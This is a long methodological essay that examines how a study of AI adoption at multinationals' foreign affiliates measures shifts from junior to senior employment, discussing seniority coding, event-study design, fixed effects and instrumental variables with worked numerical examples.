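The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* reports changes in junior and senior employment but does not explain how Chandar and Klein Teeselink distinguish the two. Business Standard refers to employees in "senior positions", which suggests that the study classifies workers by job rather than age. Klein Teeselink's UK study also reported results for junior positions, according to King's College London. It is not known how many seniority levels the new study uses, what information determines them, or whether the same scale applies to all 41 countries.

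Revelio Labs publishes its method for sorting workers by seniority, which shows the choices involved. Its *FAQs* give 2021 as the first year of its combined job-postings data. The study's data also begin in 2021, which weakly suggests that the study used Revelio's postings data.

### From a job title to a seniority level

According to Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, Revelio averages three scores for each worker. The first is based on the worker's current title, company and industry, the second on their job history, including the length and seniority of earlier jobs, and the third on their age. Revelio then uses familiar title words, such as "junior" and "director", to divide the range of averages into seven levels: entry level (for example, an accounting intern), junior (a bookkeeper), associate (a senior tax accountant), manager, director, executive and senior executive (a chief financial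 officer).

Sorting workers into only two groups requires choosing where to split the seven levels. The senior tax accountant counts as senior if the junior group stops at the second level, but as junior if it includes the third. Suppose an affiliate of 100 people has 40 in the bottom two levels, 30 associates and 30 people above them, and it hires ten more associates. The junior share falls from 40% to 36.4% if associates count as senior, but rises from 70% to 72.7% if they count as junior. The growth in senior employment that Chandar and Klein Teeselink found could therefore be growth in managers or in accountants with a few years' experience.

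### Junior, young and new

Someone in a junior position has a low-ranking job, a young worker is below a certain age, and a recent entrant is new to an occupation or to work in general. A 22-year-old trainee fits all three descriptions. A 45-year-old ward manager who leaves nursing to become a trainee software developer is in a junior position and new to the occupation, but she is not young. The OECD cites estimates from employer surveys that one in two workers completely change occupation during their lives.

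A scale like Revelio's may not count a former nurse as junior, even if she holds the same trainee job as a 22-year-old. Suppose the scale averages three scores from 1 to 7, for job title, job history and age. The 22-year-old scores 1 on all three, so his or her average is 1. The former nurse scores 1 for title, 4 for job history and 4 for age, so her average is 3, which puts her at the associate level. Payroll studies that sort workers by age, such as "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", also put her in an older group than the 22-year-old, whatever her job title.

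The junior share of all staff also differs from the junior share of new hires, which Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied in *The Broken Ladder* using 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. The junior share of new hires can change much faster, for the same reason that hiring changes faster than headcount.

### Occupations and their exposure to AI

Chandar and Klein Teeselink also found that senior employment shifts toward AI-exposed occupations, meaning that a larger share of seniors now works in them. Among juniors, their "point estimates suggest" a shift away from these occupations, wording that implies weaker statistical evidence. Both shifts can occur without individual workers changing occupation.

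To measure such shifts, researchers must assign each job to an occupation and give each occupation an exposure score. The abstract doesn't name the list of occupations or the score. According to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), Revelio removes words such as "senior" and "principal" from job titles for its US statistics. A language model then compares the title, job description, skills and career history with the occupations in O\*NET, a US government catalog, and picks the closest match. The career history helps when a title is vague. For example, someone listed only as "manager" may be classified as a technical manager because of earlier jobs in software.

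In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink explained how he calculated exposure scores in his UK study. He used other researchers' ratings of whether AI could do each task in an occupation in, for example, half the usual time. If AI could do this for eight of an occupation's 20 tasks, the occupation's score is 0.4. A firm's score is the average of its workers' occupation scores.

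The scores depend heavily on what counts as exposed. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) include an estimate that language models are relevant to about 14% of the tasks in an average occupation. The figure rises to 30–34% when tasks that also need complementary software get partial weight. The slides also criticize economists' habit of equating exposure with job loss.

Giving a whole occupation one score makes it hard to compare juniors with seniors, because a junior accountant who matches invoices gets the same score as a senior one who advises clients on tax. The score also ignores how difficult the exposed tasks are. Klein Teeselink told Singh that when AI takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people can do it, whereas more people can do the job when AI takes over the hard parts. Two occupations with a score of 0.4 could therefore offer a beginner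 very different prospects.

### How the junior share can fall without senior hiring

A company can lower its junior share just by promoting people or changing their titles. The table shows four possible changes at an affiliate that starts with 100 people, 40 of them juniors.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Total | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40.0% |
| Four juniors move up | 36 | 64 | 100 | 36.0% |
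| Eleven seniors join | 40 | 71 | 111 | 36.0% |
| Six juniors leave | 34 | 60 | 94 | 36.2% |
| Four juniors move up and three new juniors join | 39 | 64 | 103 | 37.9% |

If promotions were the only change, senior employment would rise by as much as junior employment fell, and total employment would stay the same. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that senior employment rose by more than junior employment fell, with some evidence of modest overall growth. Promotions alone cannot explain these results, but promotions combined with junior hiring can. In the last row of the table, the affiliate hires only juniors, yet its senior employment grows, its junior employment falls slightly and its total employment rises.

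Control affiliates promote people too, so comparing adopters with them removes the normal rate of promotion, and only extra promotions at adopters would affect the estimates. AI could cause some of these, for example if an analyst with an AI assistant can take on work that used to need ten years' experience. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 9% reported a promotion or other advancement that they believed was related to AI, and about 3% said they had lost a job to it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The survey doesn't show whether adopters promote more people than other firms.

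A firm that promotes such an analyst wants more senior work done, just as if it had hired an experienced outsider, unless it changes only her title. Whether a firm promotes or hires also matters to graduates looking for work, because the affiliate that promoted four people had three openings for graduates, while the one that hired eleven seniors had none.

The shift between occupations doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose 20 of the 40 juniors and 24 of the 60 seniors work in exposed occupations, and four of the exposed juniors go from "analyst" to "senior analyst". If the researchers ignore the word "senior" when they code occupations, all four stay in an exposed occupation. The exposed share then falls from 50% to 44% among juniors and rises from 40% to 44% among seniors, which matches the pattern reported in the paper's abstract.

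Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, notes that jobs such as financial analyst and programmer can lead to management jobs that are typically thought to be less exposed. If the four analysts became finance managers instead, the exposed share among seniors would fall from 40% to 37.5%. The reported shift is therefore evidence against a wave of promotions into management, but not against new titles within the same occupation.

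### Checks that would separate promotions from hiring

The abstract gives separate results for junior, senior and overall employment, but it reports none of the checks below.

The most direct check is to count outside hires, internal moves and departures separately at each level of seniority. Profile data allow this, and Revelio Labs already excludes job changes within a company from its US hiring figures. Raymond and Dillon, who counted hiring and departures separately, estimate that GitHub Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% after a year at firms that adopted it because of a contract review. The drop was mostly in the junior technical jobs that involve the most coding. Promoting existing staff would not by itself produce that result, because it doesn't change how many people a firm hires from outside.

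Researchers can also fix each worker's seniority at the level they held when they joined the affiliate. In the table, four promotions would then leave the junior share at 40%, while eleven senior hires would still cut it to 36%. With four promotions and three junior hires, the share would rise to 41.7%, because 43 of the 103 staff would have joined as juniors. An estimate that changed sign in this way would be clear evidence of promotions.

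Another option is to replace seniority levels with years since a person's first job. A new title can't change that number, though this measure would count the former nurse as an experienced developer. Chandar and Klein Teeselink could also use their job postings to see whether adopters' affiliates advertised more senior jobs. If the affiliates did not, promotions would become a more likely explanation, although firms fill many senior jobs without advertising.

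Data on actual pay would help distinguish real promotions from empty titles, but Revelio Labs estimates each salary with a model that uses the job title and seniority level, among other things. An analyst given a grander title could therefore appear to earn more even if her pay had not changed.

### Titles that vary between countries and change over time

The same title can mean different things in different places. A vice president at a large American bank may manage nobody, while a vice president at a small manufacturer may be second in command. Revelio Labs accounts for the company and industry when it scores a title, but the titles are also in many languages. The company says it can translate all of them and has more precise models of its own for seven languages, including Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. Arabic is not among the seven, so a study that relied on these translations might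 make more mistakes in Saudi Arabia than in Brazil. A study could instead rate each title by how many years after graduation people in that country usually first hold it.

Comparing affiliates within a country removes much of this problem. If Brazilian "coordinators" are wrongly classified as seniors, the error affects both adopters' affiliates and control affiliates in Brazil. Comparing banks with banks does the same for titles peculiar to banking. Neither method helps when comparing effects between countries, because the measured shift will tend to be smaller in a country where the scale separates juniors from seniors poorly.

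Title inflation, in which firms give grander titles for the same work, cancels out of the comparison only if it happens at the same rate in both groups. Suppose every affiliate starts with 40 juniors among 100 staff and gives two of them senior titles each year. After two years the junior share is 36% everywhere, and the comparison shows no difference. If adopters instead give senior titles to three juniors a year, perhaps to keep employees whose AI skills other firms want, their share falls to 34%. The comparison then shows a false decline of 2 percentage points, about as large as the one the study reports. A scale like Revelio's would reduce this error because the title affects only one of its three scores, but who counts as senior would then depend more on age and job history.

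Multinationals complicate the sorting because headquarters often sets job titles for the whole company. In São Paulo, an American bank may use its American titles while a German bank uses German ones. Looking at changes over time removes this difference as long as neither bank changes its system. But if the American bank moves its analysts up a grade worldwide in 2024, the junior share will fall at all of its foreign affiliates at once. If those affiliates are in 20 countries, that one decision could look like consistent evidence from 20 labor markets. Researchers could find such cases by looking for months in which many of a company's affiliates suddenly gain seniors and lose the same number of juniors.

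## Which affiliates are compared, and over what period?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink use an instrumented event study to compare how the junior share changes over time at adopters' affiliates and at control affiliates. The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* gives the results relative to "comparable control affiliates", but it does not include the equation, define "comparable" or report any estimates for the period before adoption. Their equation probably follows the standard form for event studies in outline.

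### From four numbers to an equation

The simplest version of the comparison needs only four averages. The junior shares in this example are invented.

| | Before adoption | After adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' affiliates | 42% | 39% | −3 points |
| Control affiliates | 40% | 39% | −1 point |

If the parallel trends assumption holds, the adopters' share would have fallen by 1 percentage point without AI, as the controls' did. The estimated effect of adoption is therefore −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points.

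With many periods, the comparison becomes an equation. For affiliate *a* in period *t*, a standard version is:

**junior share(a, t) = affiliate effect(a) + country-industry-period effect(c, i, t) + Σ β(k) × D(k, a, t) + error(a, t)**

*c* is the country where the affiliate operates, and *i* is its industry. D(k, a, t) equals 1 if the affiliate's company adopted AI exactly *k* periods before *t*, and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 if the company never adopts. Before adoption, *k* is negative. The sum leaves out *k* = −1, the period just before adoption, which serves as the baseline. If the periods are quarters, β(4) is the change in the gap between adopters' affiliates and control affiliates from the quarter before adoption to a year after it. The error term contains everything else that affects the junior share. An instrumented version in effect replaces actual adoption with the part of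 it that the instrument predicts.

Researchers can estimate the same equation for other outcomes, such as the number of seniors or the share of staff in exposed occupations. For headcounts they often use logarithms, which turn the coefficients into approximate percentage changes. This could hide job losses, because zero has no logarithm. An affiliate that loses its last junior drops out of the estimate for juniors, and one that closes drops out altogether.

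Small affiliates also raise the question of how much each affiliate should count. If nine affiliates with 20 staff each see no change, and one with 1,820 staff sees its junior share fall by 4 percentage points, the average fall per affiliate is 0.4 points. Weighted by staff, the average fall is 3.6 points. The unweighted average reflects a typical affiliate, and the weighted one the affiliate where a typical employee works. It's unclear which Chandar and Klein Teeselink estimate.

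### When the clock starts

In most event studies of adoption, researchers count time from each company's own start date, which here is when its job advertisements first qualify it as an adopter. An instrumented study might instead count from adoption elsewhere in the company, which depends less on one affiliate's own plans. The data run from January 2021 to March 2026, so the adoption date determines how long researchers can follow a company afterward.

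| Month of adoption | Months of data before | Months of data after |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 24 | 38 |
| January 2024 | 36 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 48 | 14 |

Only early adopters contribute to the estimates three years after adoption, which can distort how the effect appears to change over time. If AI immediately and permanently cut the junior share by 3 points at companies that adopted in 2023 and by 1 point at an equal number that adopted in 2025, the average effect would be −2 points after one year and −3 points after three. The effect would seem to grow even though it had not changed at any company. Researchers can avoid this by using the same companies for every period, but this shortens the window they can study.

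Business Standard reported that senior employment at adopters rose by 6.7% "over five years." This probably refers to the whole period that the data cover, not the time since adoption, because a company that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's release has at most 40 months of data after adoption.

A simpler design uses ChatGPT's release as the start date for every company. Klein Teeselink did this in his UK study, as he explained to Singh. Hosseini and Lichtinger used both approaches for US firms, first comparing adopters with non-adopters from the first quarter of 2023 and then using differences in when firms adopted. A common date avoids errors in individual adoption dates, but it counts 2023 and 2024 as post-adoption years for a company that adopted in 2025, which makes any effect look smaller.

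### Which shocks the fixed effects remove

The affiliate effects and country-industry-period effects in the equation are **fixed effects**, constants that a regression estimates separately for each affiliate or group. They absorb whatever the observations in that group have in common. Researchers can choose among several kinds, depending on which shocks they want to control for.

| Fixed effect for each | What it removes |
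|---|---|
| Affiliate | Lasting differences, such as a research center's preference for experienced staff |
| Period | Worldwide changes, such as a general slowdown in graduate hiring |
| Host country and period | National changes, such as a recession in Brazil |
| Host country, industry and period | Changes in one country's industry, such as a downturn in Brazilian banking |
| Home country and period | Changes at all companies from one country, such as an effect of a weaker yen on Japanese firms |

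Period effects matter because hiring was changing before generative AI spread. Iscenko and Millet, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, found that postings in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Those postings have since fallen roughly in parallel for junior and senior jobs. A study without period effects could attribute part of that decline to AI.

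Period effects alone cannot isolate AI's effect if adopters and controls work in different places or industries. Suppose the table of four averages describes eight affiliates, four belonging to adopters and four controls. Three of the adopters' affiliates are banks in Brazil and one is a retailer in the United Kingdom, while one control is a bank in Brazil and three are retailers in the United Kingdom. AI has no effect on any of them, but a downturn leads every bank in Brazil to stop hiring graduates, and the banks' junior shares fall by 4 points. The retailers' junior shares do not change. The average change is then −3 points for the adopters' affiliates and −1 point for the controls, as in the table.

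An equation with only affiliate and period effects would attribute the 2-point difference to AI. Country-industry-period effects would remove the difference, because they compare banks in Brazil only with other banks in Brazil, and retailers in Britain only with other retailers in Britain. But many affiliates may have no suitable comparison. If all the foreign-owned banks in a small country belong to early adopters, there are no non-adopters' banks to compare them with.

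Two banks in the same city can face different shocks if their parent companies come from different countries. Kim, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Exchange Rate Transmission through Multinational Firms*, studied Japanese multinationals during the sharp fall of the yen in 2021–22. Foreign affiliates more exposed to the exchange rate expanded their activity and earned more profit. Host-country effects would not remove this growth from a comparison between Japanese-owned and German-owned banks in São Paulo. Effects for each home country and period would remove the average change among Japanese affiliates, but not the difference between those with more and less exposure to the yen.

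A shock to a single company is harder to remove. For example, a new chief executive might adopt AI and reorganize the foreign offices in the same month. A fixed effect for each company and period would remove the effect of the reorganization, but it would also remove the effect of adoption if the study classifies whole companies as adopters.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) controlled for such shocks by comparing groups of workers within US firms, and still found a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in exposed occupations. Chandar and Klein Teeselink partly control for these shocks by using the junior share. If a company's new strategy expands both its junior and senior staff by 10%, the junior share stays the same. But the share falls if the strategy favors experienced staff, whether or not AI is the reason.

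### Choosing comparable affiliates

Chandar and Klein Teeselink use other affiliates as controls, which avoids comparing multinationals with local firms that may pay less or hire differently. It isn't clear whether the controls come from companies that adopt later, companies that never adopt, or both. Later adopters probably resemble early adopters more closely, but they can serve as controls only until they adopt. Companies that never adopt can serve throughout, but those that had not advertised for AI skills by March 2026 may be unusual in other ways.

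Researchers often narrow the choice of controls by matching each adopter's affiliate with the most similar ones. They might require the same country and industry, then choose the affiliate closest in size, junior share and recent growth. When there are many characteristics to match, they can instead estimate each affiliate's probability of belonging to an adopter and match on that probability. *Multinationals, Robots, and the Labor Share* (2024) is a matched event study of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2017. The event was acquisition by a multinational, and matching helped to account for multinationals not buying firms at random. After an acquisition, firms became more likely to use robots and the labor share fell.

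Matching can create a false effect when the two groups normally differ. For example, junior shares might average 36% at adopters' affiliates and 44% at other affiliates, and vary from year to year. A researcher who matches on the 2022 share will pick controls that happened to be near 36% that year. If the controls' average then rises back to 40% while the adopters' stays at 36%, the junior share at adopters falls by 4 points relative to the controls, even if AI has no effect.

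This error could matter because Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot had older workforces. If adopters' affiliates also tend to have lower junior shares, careless matching would produce the kind of decline that Chandar and Klein Teeselink report. Matching on an average over several years reduces the problem, but their data cover less than two years before ChatGPT's release.

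Adoption can also change the control affiliates. Two affiliates in the same city might each start with 40 juniors and 60 seniors. If three seniors leave the control affiliate to join the adopter, the adopter's junior share falls to 38.8% and the control's rises to 41.2%. The comparison shows a decline of 2.4 points, twice the change at the adopter, even though the city has the same number of seniors as before. This matters because most of the reported shift comes from senior growth. Comparing affiliates within the same country and industry removes many other shocks, but it makes this problem more likely because those affiliates compete for the same staff.

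### Trends before adoption

The coefficients for the periods before adoption provide a partial test of parallel trends. If adopters' affiliates and controls followed similar trends before adoption, β(k) should be close to zero for every negative *k*. The coefficients should come with confidence intervals, which show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The abstract gives neither the coefficients nor the intervals, so readers can't judge from it how similar the trends were.

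Klein Teeselink told Singh that in his UK study, firms and occupations with high and low AI exposure behaved "very similarly" before ChatGPT, in both employment and pay, and then gradually diverged. That is encouraging for the UK study, but it is little evidence about adopters, because exposure depends on the kinds of jobs a firm already has, whereas companies choose to adopt AI, and Copilot's early adopters were already hiring heavily. An instrumented study also needs to show that earlier trends were similar at affiliates the instrument pushes strongly toward adoption and at those it barely affects.

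Flat trends before adoption are less reassuring when the estimates are imprecise. For example, the junior share at adopters' affiliates could have been falling by 0.2 points a quarter relative to controls for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap would then be 1.4 points higher eight quarters before adoption than in the quarter just before it. If the confidence interval extended 1.6 points either side, it would include zero, and a researcher might conclude that the trends were parallel. By eight quarters after adoption, the same drift would have lowered the gap by 1.8 points from the same baseline, almost as much as the 1.9-point decline that Business Standard reported for the study. Researchers can calculate how steep a trend would have to be to explain their result, and check whether the earlier data rule it out.

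Affiliates of one company share a headquarters and an adoption decision, so they are not independent, and the confidence intervals have to account for that. Suppose every company has 20 affiliates, and the errors of any two affiliates of the same company have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimated effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large as it would be with independent affiliates. The confidence interval is 2.6 times as wide, because its width depends on the square root of the variance. An analyst who ignored the correlation would report an interval of ±0.6 points when the correct one was ±1.6.

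Companies might also change their hiring because they expect to adopt AI. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his UK results could reflect firms hiring less because they did not know whether they would need the staff in a few years. Such a pause at a future adopter would lower the junior share before adoption and make the baseline too low. If the pause had already lowered the share by half a point, a total decline of 2 points would appear as 1.5. Control companies might pause hiring for the same reason, and the comparison would then miss part of AI's effect on both groups.

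Precise, flat trends also cannot rule out a change that begins at the same time as adoption. In the case of the new chief executive, both groups could have moved together for years before the reorganization, so data from the earlier periods would not reveal the problem.

### When companies adopt at different times

Staggered adoption causes problems when a regression uses companies that have already adopted AI as controls for those adopting later. In this example, AI lowers the junior share by 1 point for each year since adoption, and nothing else affects that share. One company adopts AI at the start of 2023, another at the start of 2025, and a third never does.

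| Junior share at end of year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts in 2023 | 40% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Adopts in 2025 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| Never adopts | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

During 2025, the junior share falls by 1 point at the company that has just adopted AI. Comparing this company with the one that never adopts gives the correct estimate of the effect, −1 point. Comparing it with the company that adopted in 2023 gives an estimate of zero, because that company's junior share is still falling by 1 point a year.

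A conventional regression, with company and year effects and a single variable for having adopted AI, mixes both comparisons. For this table, it gives an effect of −1.1 points, while the true average over the four company-years after adoption is −1.75 points. The error arises because the effect grows over time, which is plausible for AI. Bonin and colleagues found that after two years, Danish adopters had fallen 6% further behind their earlier employment path than non-adopters had, and 11% further by late 2025.

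An event study, which estimates a separate coefficient for each period, only partly solves the problem. If AI affects early and late adopters differently, a conventional event study can mix effects from different periods, including periods before adoption. Using an instrument doesn't solve the problem either, because the regression can still compare affiliates that the instrument affects late with those it affected early.

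One solution is a stacked design. *AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, uses one to study patenting at firms that installed AI products at different times. Researchers usually create a separate dataset for each adoption date, containing the companies that adopted then and controls that did not adopt during the period studied. They then line up the datasets by time since adoption and combine them. In the table, the company that adopts in 2025 could serve as a control for the early adopter through 2024, but only the company that never adopts could do so in 2025.

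Bonin and colleagues took a simpler approach and followed only firms that first used AI in 2023, so they had no later adopters to compare with earlier ones. Chandar and Klein Teeselink don't say in their abstract how they handle staggered adoption. Any method that excludes previous adopters from the controls leaves fewer companies for comparison as AI spreads, so the estimates for 2025 and 2026 may depend on a small control group.

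### Checks on the comparison

The abstract also reports no results from changing the controls, the sample or the adoption dates. The choice of controls is the most important of these to test. If the junior share fell by a similar amount whether the controls were later adopters or companies that never adopt, the decline would be less likely to come from peculiarities of either control group. Researchers could also use controls from the same industry in a neighboring country, which are less likely to lose staff to the adopters. A much smaller effect with these controls would suggest that adopters had been hiring seniors from the original controls.

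The simplest check on the sample is to leave out one country, industry or large company at a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also left out occupations suited to remote work, and their US results held. The same test would be useful for foreign affiliates, because companies can move remote jobs between countries for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out affiliates that gained staff through acquisitions would show whether takeovers explain the growth in senior employment.

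To test the adoption dates, researchers can leave out the six months on either side of adoption, when a small dating error matters most. They can also pretend that each company adopted AI a year earlier and use only data from before the real date. If the false adoption appears to have an effect, either trends already differed before adoption or the recorded dates are too late.

Another test assigns false adoption dates at random to companies that never adopted AI and repeats the analysis 1,000 times with different assignments. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs produce a decline as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test cannot rule out that the decline came from a reorganization that companies tend to carry out when they adopt AI, because companies given false dates would have no reason to reorganize then.

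## What does the instrument do, and when would it fail?

An affiliate may reorganize at the same time as it adopts AI. An instrument can address this problem by using only the part of adoption that comes from a source unrelated to the affiliate's own plans.

The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* describes the event study as "instrumented" but does not identify the instrument or report the first stage, and Business Standard does not mention an instrument. The focus on foreign affiliates is the best clue to the reasoning behind the instrument. Suppose a German carmaker has a sales office in São Paulo with 60 staff. Headquarters may buy AI tools, but probably not because that office plans to replace trainees with experienced salespeople. If the tools then reach São Paulo, the office has adopted AI for a reason that has little to do with its own hiring.

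The same reasoning does not work for headquarters staff, because the managers who choose the software also decide whom to hire. It is also weaker for very large affiliates, since a company with more employees in India than at home may well choose its tools with the Indian workforce in mind.

Several instruments would fit this reasoning. Chandar and Klein Teeselink may have used one of those below or something different.

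| Possible instrument | Why it could shift adoption at an affiliate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption at headquarters | Headquarters may buy software for the whole company | Other head-office decisions also reach the affiliate |
| AI adoption at the company's affiliates in other countries | Offices copy each other and share licenses | A new strategy can change all the affiliates at once |
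| AI exposure of the company's home workforce before ChatGPT | Companies with many exposed jobs have more reason to buy AI | These companies may differ in other ways, such as remote work |

If the study compares affiliates only within the same country and industry, the instrument also has to vary between companies. The date a chatbot became available in Brazil would not work, because it is the same for every bank there.

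### From a difference in adoption to an effect

Researchers using an instrument usually start with an equation for adoption:

**adoption(a, t) = affiliate effect(a) + country-industry-period effect(c, i, t) + π × instrument(a, t) + error(a, t)**

The coefficient π is the first stage, the amount by which the instrument changes adoption. Estimating the same equation with the junior share as the outcome gives the **reduced form**, the effect of the instrument on the junior share. The effect of adoption on the junior share is the reduced form divided by the first stage. In *AI and services-led growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) estimated a first stage for adoption inferred from job adverts in India, so there is a precedent for using an instrument with this kind of measure.

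In an invented example, the instrument is a company-wide AI license bought by headquarters. Among affiliates with a license, 30% adopt AI, compared with 10% of those without, a difference of 20 percentage points. The junior share falls by 0.4 percentage points more at the affiliates with a license, so the implied effect of adoption is a fall of 0.4 / 0.20 = 2 percentage points.

Dividing works because the license changes the behavior of only some affiliates.

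| Type of affiliate | Number per 100 | Contribution to the 0.4-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts with or without a license | 10 | None |
| Adopts only with a license | 20 | 20 × 2 / 100 = 0.4 points |
| Does not adopt either way | 70 | None |

The 10 affiliates that would adopt anyway may also lose juniors, but any such losses occur in both groups and cancel out. The whole difference between the groups must come from the other 20 adopters.

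Business Standard reported a 1.9-point fall in the junior share, but it's unclear whether that figure has already been divided by the first stage. If it has, it is an effect per adopter, and with a first stage of 20 percentage points, the junior shares of affiliates with and without the instrument differ by only 0.38 points. If it hasn't, it is a reduced form, and the effect per adopter would be 9.5 points, which seems implausibly large for companies that mostly still employ plenty of juniors. A stronger first stage would bring the two interpretations closer together.

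The first stage also has to be precise. Researchers usually judge this by the F-statistic, which for a single instrument is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, squared. A first stage of 20 points with a standard error of 4 has an F-statistic of 25. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be at least 10, although some econometricians now want a much higher value.

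If the standard error were 10 points, the F-statistic would be only 4, and the 95% confidence interval for the first stage would run from 0.4 to 39.6 points. Dividing the same 0.4-point fall by those two values gives an effect between 1 and 100 points. Thousands of affiliates would not necessarily prevent this, because if the instrument is a decision at headquarters, the precision depends mostly on the number of companies.

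### What else could reach the affiliate?

For the license to be a valid instrument, it must affect the junior share in São Paulo only by leading the São Paulo office to adopt AI. This condition is called the exclusion restriction, and there are several reasons to doubt that it holds for multinationals.

In their slides on AI in multinationals, Calvino and colleagues note that multinationals helped spread earlier digital technologies between countries. That supports the first stage, since it suggests that adoption in one part of a company leads to adoption in others. But they also note that multinationals spread best practices across borders, and a new way of managing people can change the junior share by itself. For example, a head office that rolls out AI might also remove a layer of junior coordinators from every office.

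The takeovers of Spanish manufacturers in *Multinationals, Robots, and the Labor Share* brought other fundamental changes along with robots, so using a takeover as an instrument for robots would attribute the effects of those changes to robots. A head office's decision to adopt AI is a much smaller event than a takeover, but it may also have come with other changes.

Even a minor change in management could matter, because dividing by the first stage magnifies small differences. At an affiliate with 250 staff, promoting one more junior employee to a senior role lowers the junior share by 0.4 points, the entire difference in the license example. If a new promotion policy came with the license and accounted for half of that difference, the true effect of adoption would be 1 point instead of 2.

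This bias grows as the first stage weakens. A policy that directly lowers the junior share by 0.1 points adds 0.5 points to the estimated effect when the first stage is 20 points, and 2 points when the first stage is 5.

A company might move junior work between countries while it adopts AI. Suppose it has offices in London and Kraków, each with 100 staff, 40 of them juniors. If it moves five junior jobs from London to Kraków, the junior share falls to 36.8% in London and rises to 42.9% in Kraków. The average of the two hardly changes, so moves between foreign affiliates can't explain much of an overall decline. But if the jobs go to headquarters or an outside contractor, only London's decline appears among the foreign affiliates.

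Junior losses were larger in richer economies, as one would expect if companies were moving junior work to cheaper places. But Business Standard lists Brazil among the countries where companies shifted away from juniors, so the shift was not confined to rich countries. The article gives no separate results for India or the Philippines, where companies often move office work.

AI could itself cause a company to move jobs from London to Kraków, perhaps because translation tools let staff there answer British customers. The decline in London would then be a real effect of AI on that office, but the company as a whole would want as many juniors as before.

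If parent companies that were doing well also bought AI, an instrument based on adoption at headquarters would pick up some wage and staffing changes that AI did not cause. Kim and colleagues show that a shock can change staffing at both ends of a multinational even when AI plays no role. When the yen fell, Japanese parents with more exposed affiliates raised average wages and shifted employment toward offices that handled sales and purchasing. Kim and colleagues explain this with a model in which headquarters has limited support to divide between its domestic business and its foreign affiliates.

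Parent companies that adopt AI differ from those that don't. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) linked company accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organizations, to financial data. Among US public companies, adopters tended to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more heavily on research and on sales and administration. Affiliate fixed effects would not correct for these differences if research-heavy companies were already moving toward experienced staff in those years for other reasons.

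A company-wide policy on remote work is an especially difficult rival explanation because it is related to both AI adoption and junior hiring. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms that advertised more remote jobs during the pandemic later mentioned generative AI in a larger share of their postings. When Lambert and Schindler looked at exposure to remote work and to generative AI separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025.

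Managers may prefer experienced people for remote jobs because junior workers are harder to train at a distance. If headquarters sets one remote-work policy for every country, foreign affiliates could lose junior workers for this reason, and an analyst could easily attribute the loss to AI.

**AI at headquarters.** Headquarters might also use AI to do work that juniors in São Paulo used to do. If adoption means AI use in the São Paulo office, this violates the exclusion restriction and makes the estimate too large, but it doesn't if adoption means AI use in the company as a whole.

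### Evidence for and against these threats

The abstract reports no tests of the exclusion restriction, but some of its results are relevant to whether the restriction holds. Cost cutting alone does not explain well a decline that came mainly from growth in senior employment.

Senior employment also shifted toward AI-exposed occupations, and a general reorganization wouldn't necessarily favor jobs that AI can help with. This shift is some evidence that AI itself played a part. It is weaker evidence against remote work as an explanation because, as Lambert and Schindler point out, people can often do the most AI-exposed jobs from home.

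Researchers could test whether remote work explains the decline in the junior share by comparing affiliates that had similar shares of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. If the decline were just as large among these affiliates, remote work would be an unlikely explanation. The remote-job shares need to predate ChatGPT because AI may have changed how much remote work companies allow since then.

Another check uses workplaces where the instrument should have little effect. A chatbot license should barely change the mix of junior and senior staff at a warehouse. If the junior share falls as much there as in offices, something other than AI is probably responsible. Online profiles miss many warehouse workers, so this test would be fairly weak if the study's employment records came from profiles.

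Researchers could also check whether junior shares abroad tended to fall after headquarters introduced other technology, such as new accounting software in 2021. If they did, head offices may reorganize whenever they buy new systems. This test resembles Raymond and Dillon's check on contract reviews held before GitHub Copilot existed.

As a further test, researchers could compare estimates from two instruments, such as AI adoption at headquarters and the home workforce's AI exposure before ChatGPT. Very different estimates would suggest that at least one instrument is invalid or that the two affect different kinds of companies. Similar estimates would be less informative if the same remote-work policy biased both.

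No test can prove that the exclusion restriction holds, so some researchers calculate how large a violation would have to be to overturn their result. In the license example, a direct effect of 0.4 points would reduce the estimated effect of AI to zero. A reader can then judge whether a new promotion policy could plausibly have an effect that large.

### Whose effect does the study estimate?

Even if the instrument is valid, the estimate covers only affiliates whose adoption depends on the instrument, such as the 20 in every 100 in the license example. Economists call these affiliates **compliers** and call the estimate a local average treatment effect.

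Other adopters may have different results. Suppose the 10 affiliates that adopt AI on their own have found especially good uses for it, and their junior share falls by 5 points. The instrument's estimate would still be 2 points, although the average fall among all 30 adopters at companies with a license would be 3.

Raymond and Dillon state the same limit by describing their result as an effect among "review-induced adopters". For an instrument based on headquarters, the compliers would probably be affiliates of centrally run companies, which use the same software as the rest of the company. Affiliates that choose their own tools, or whose local rules or customers prevent them from using AI, would have less influence on the estimate.

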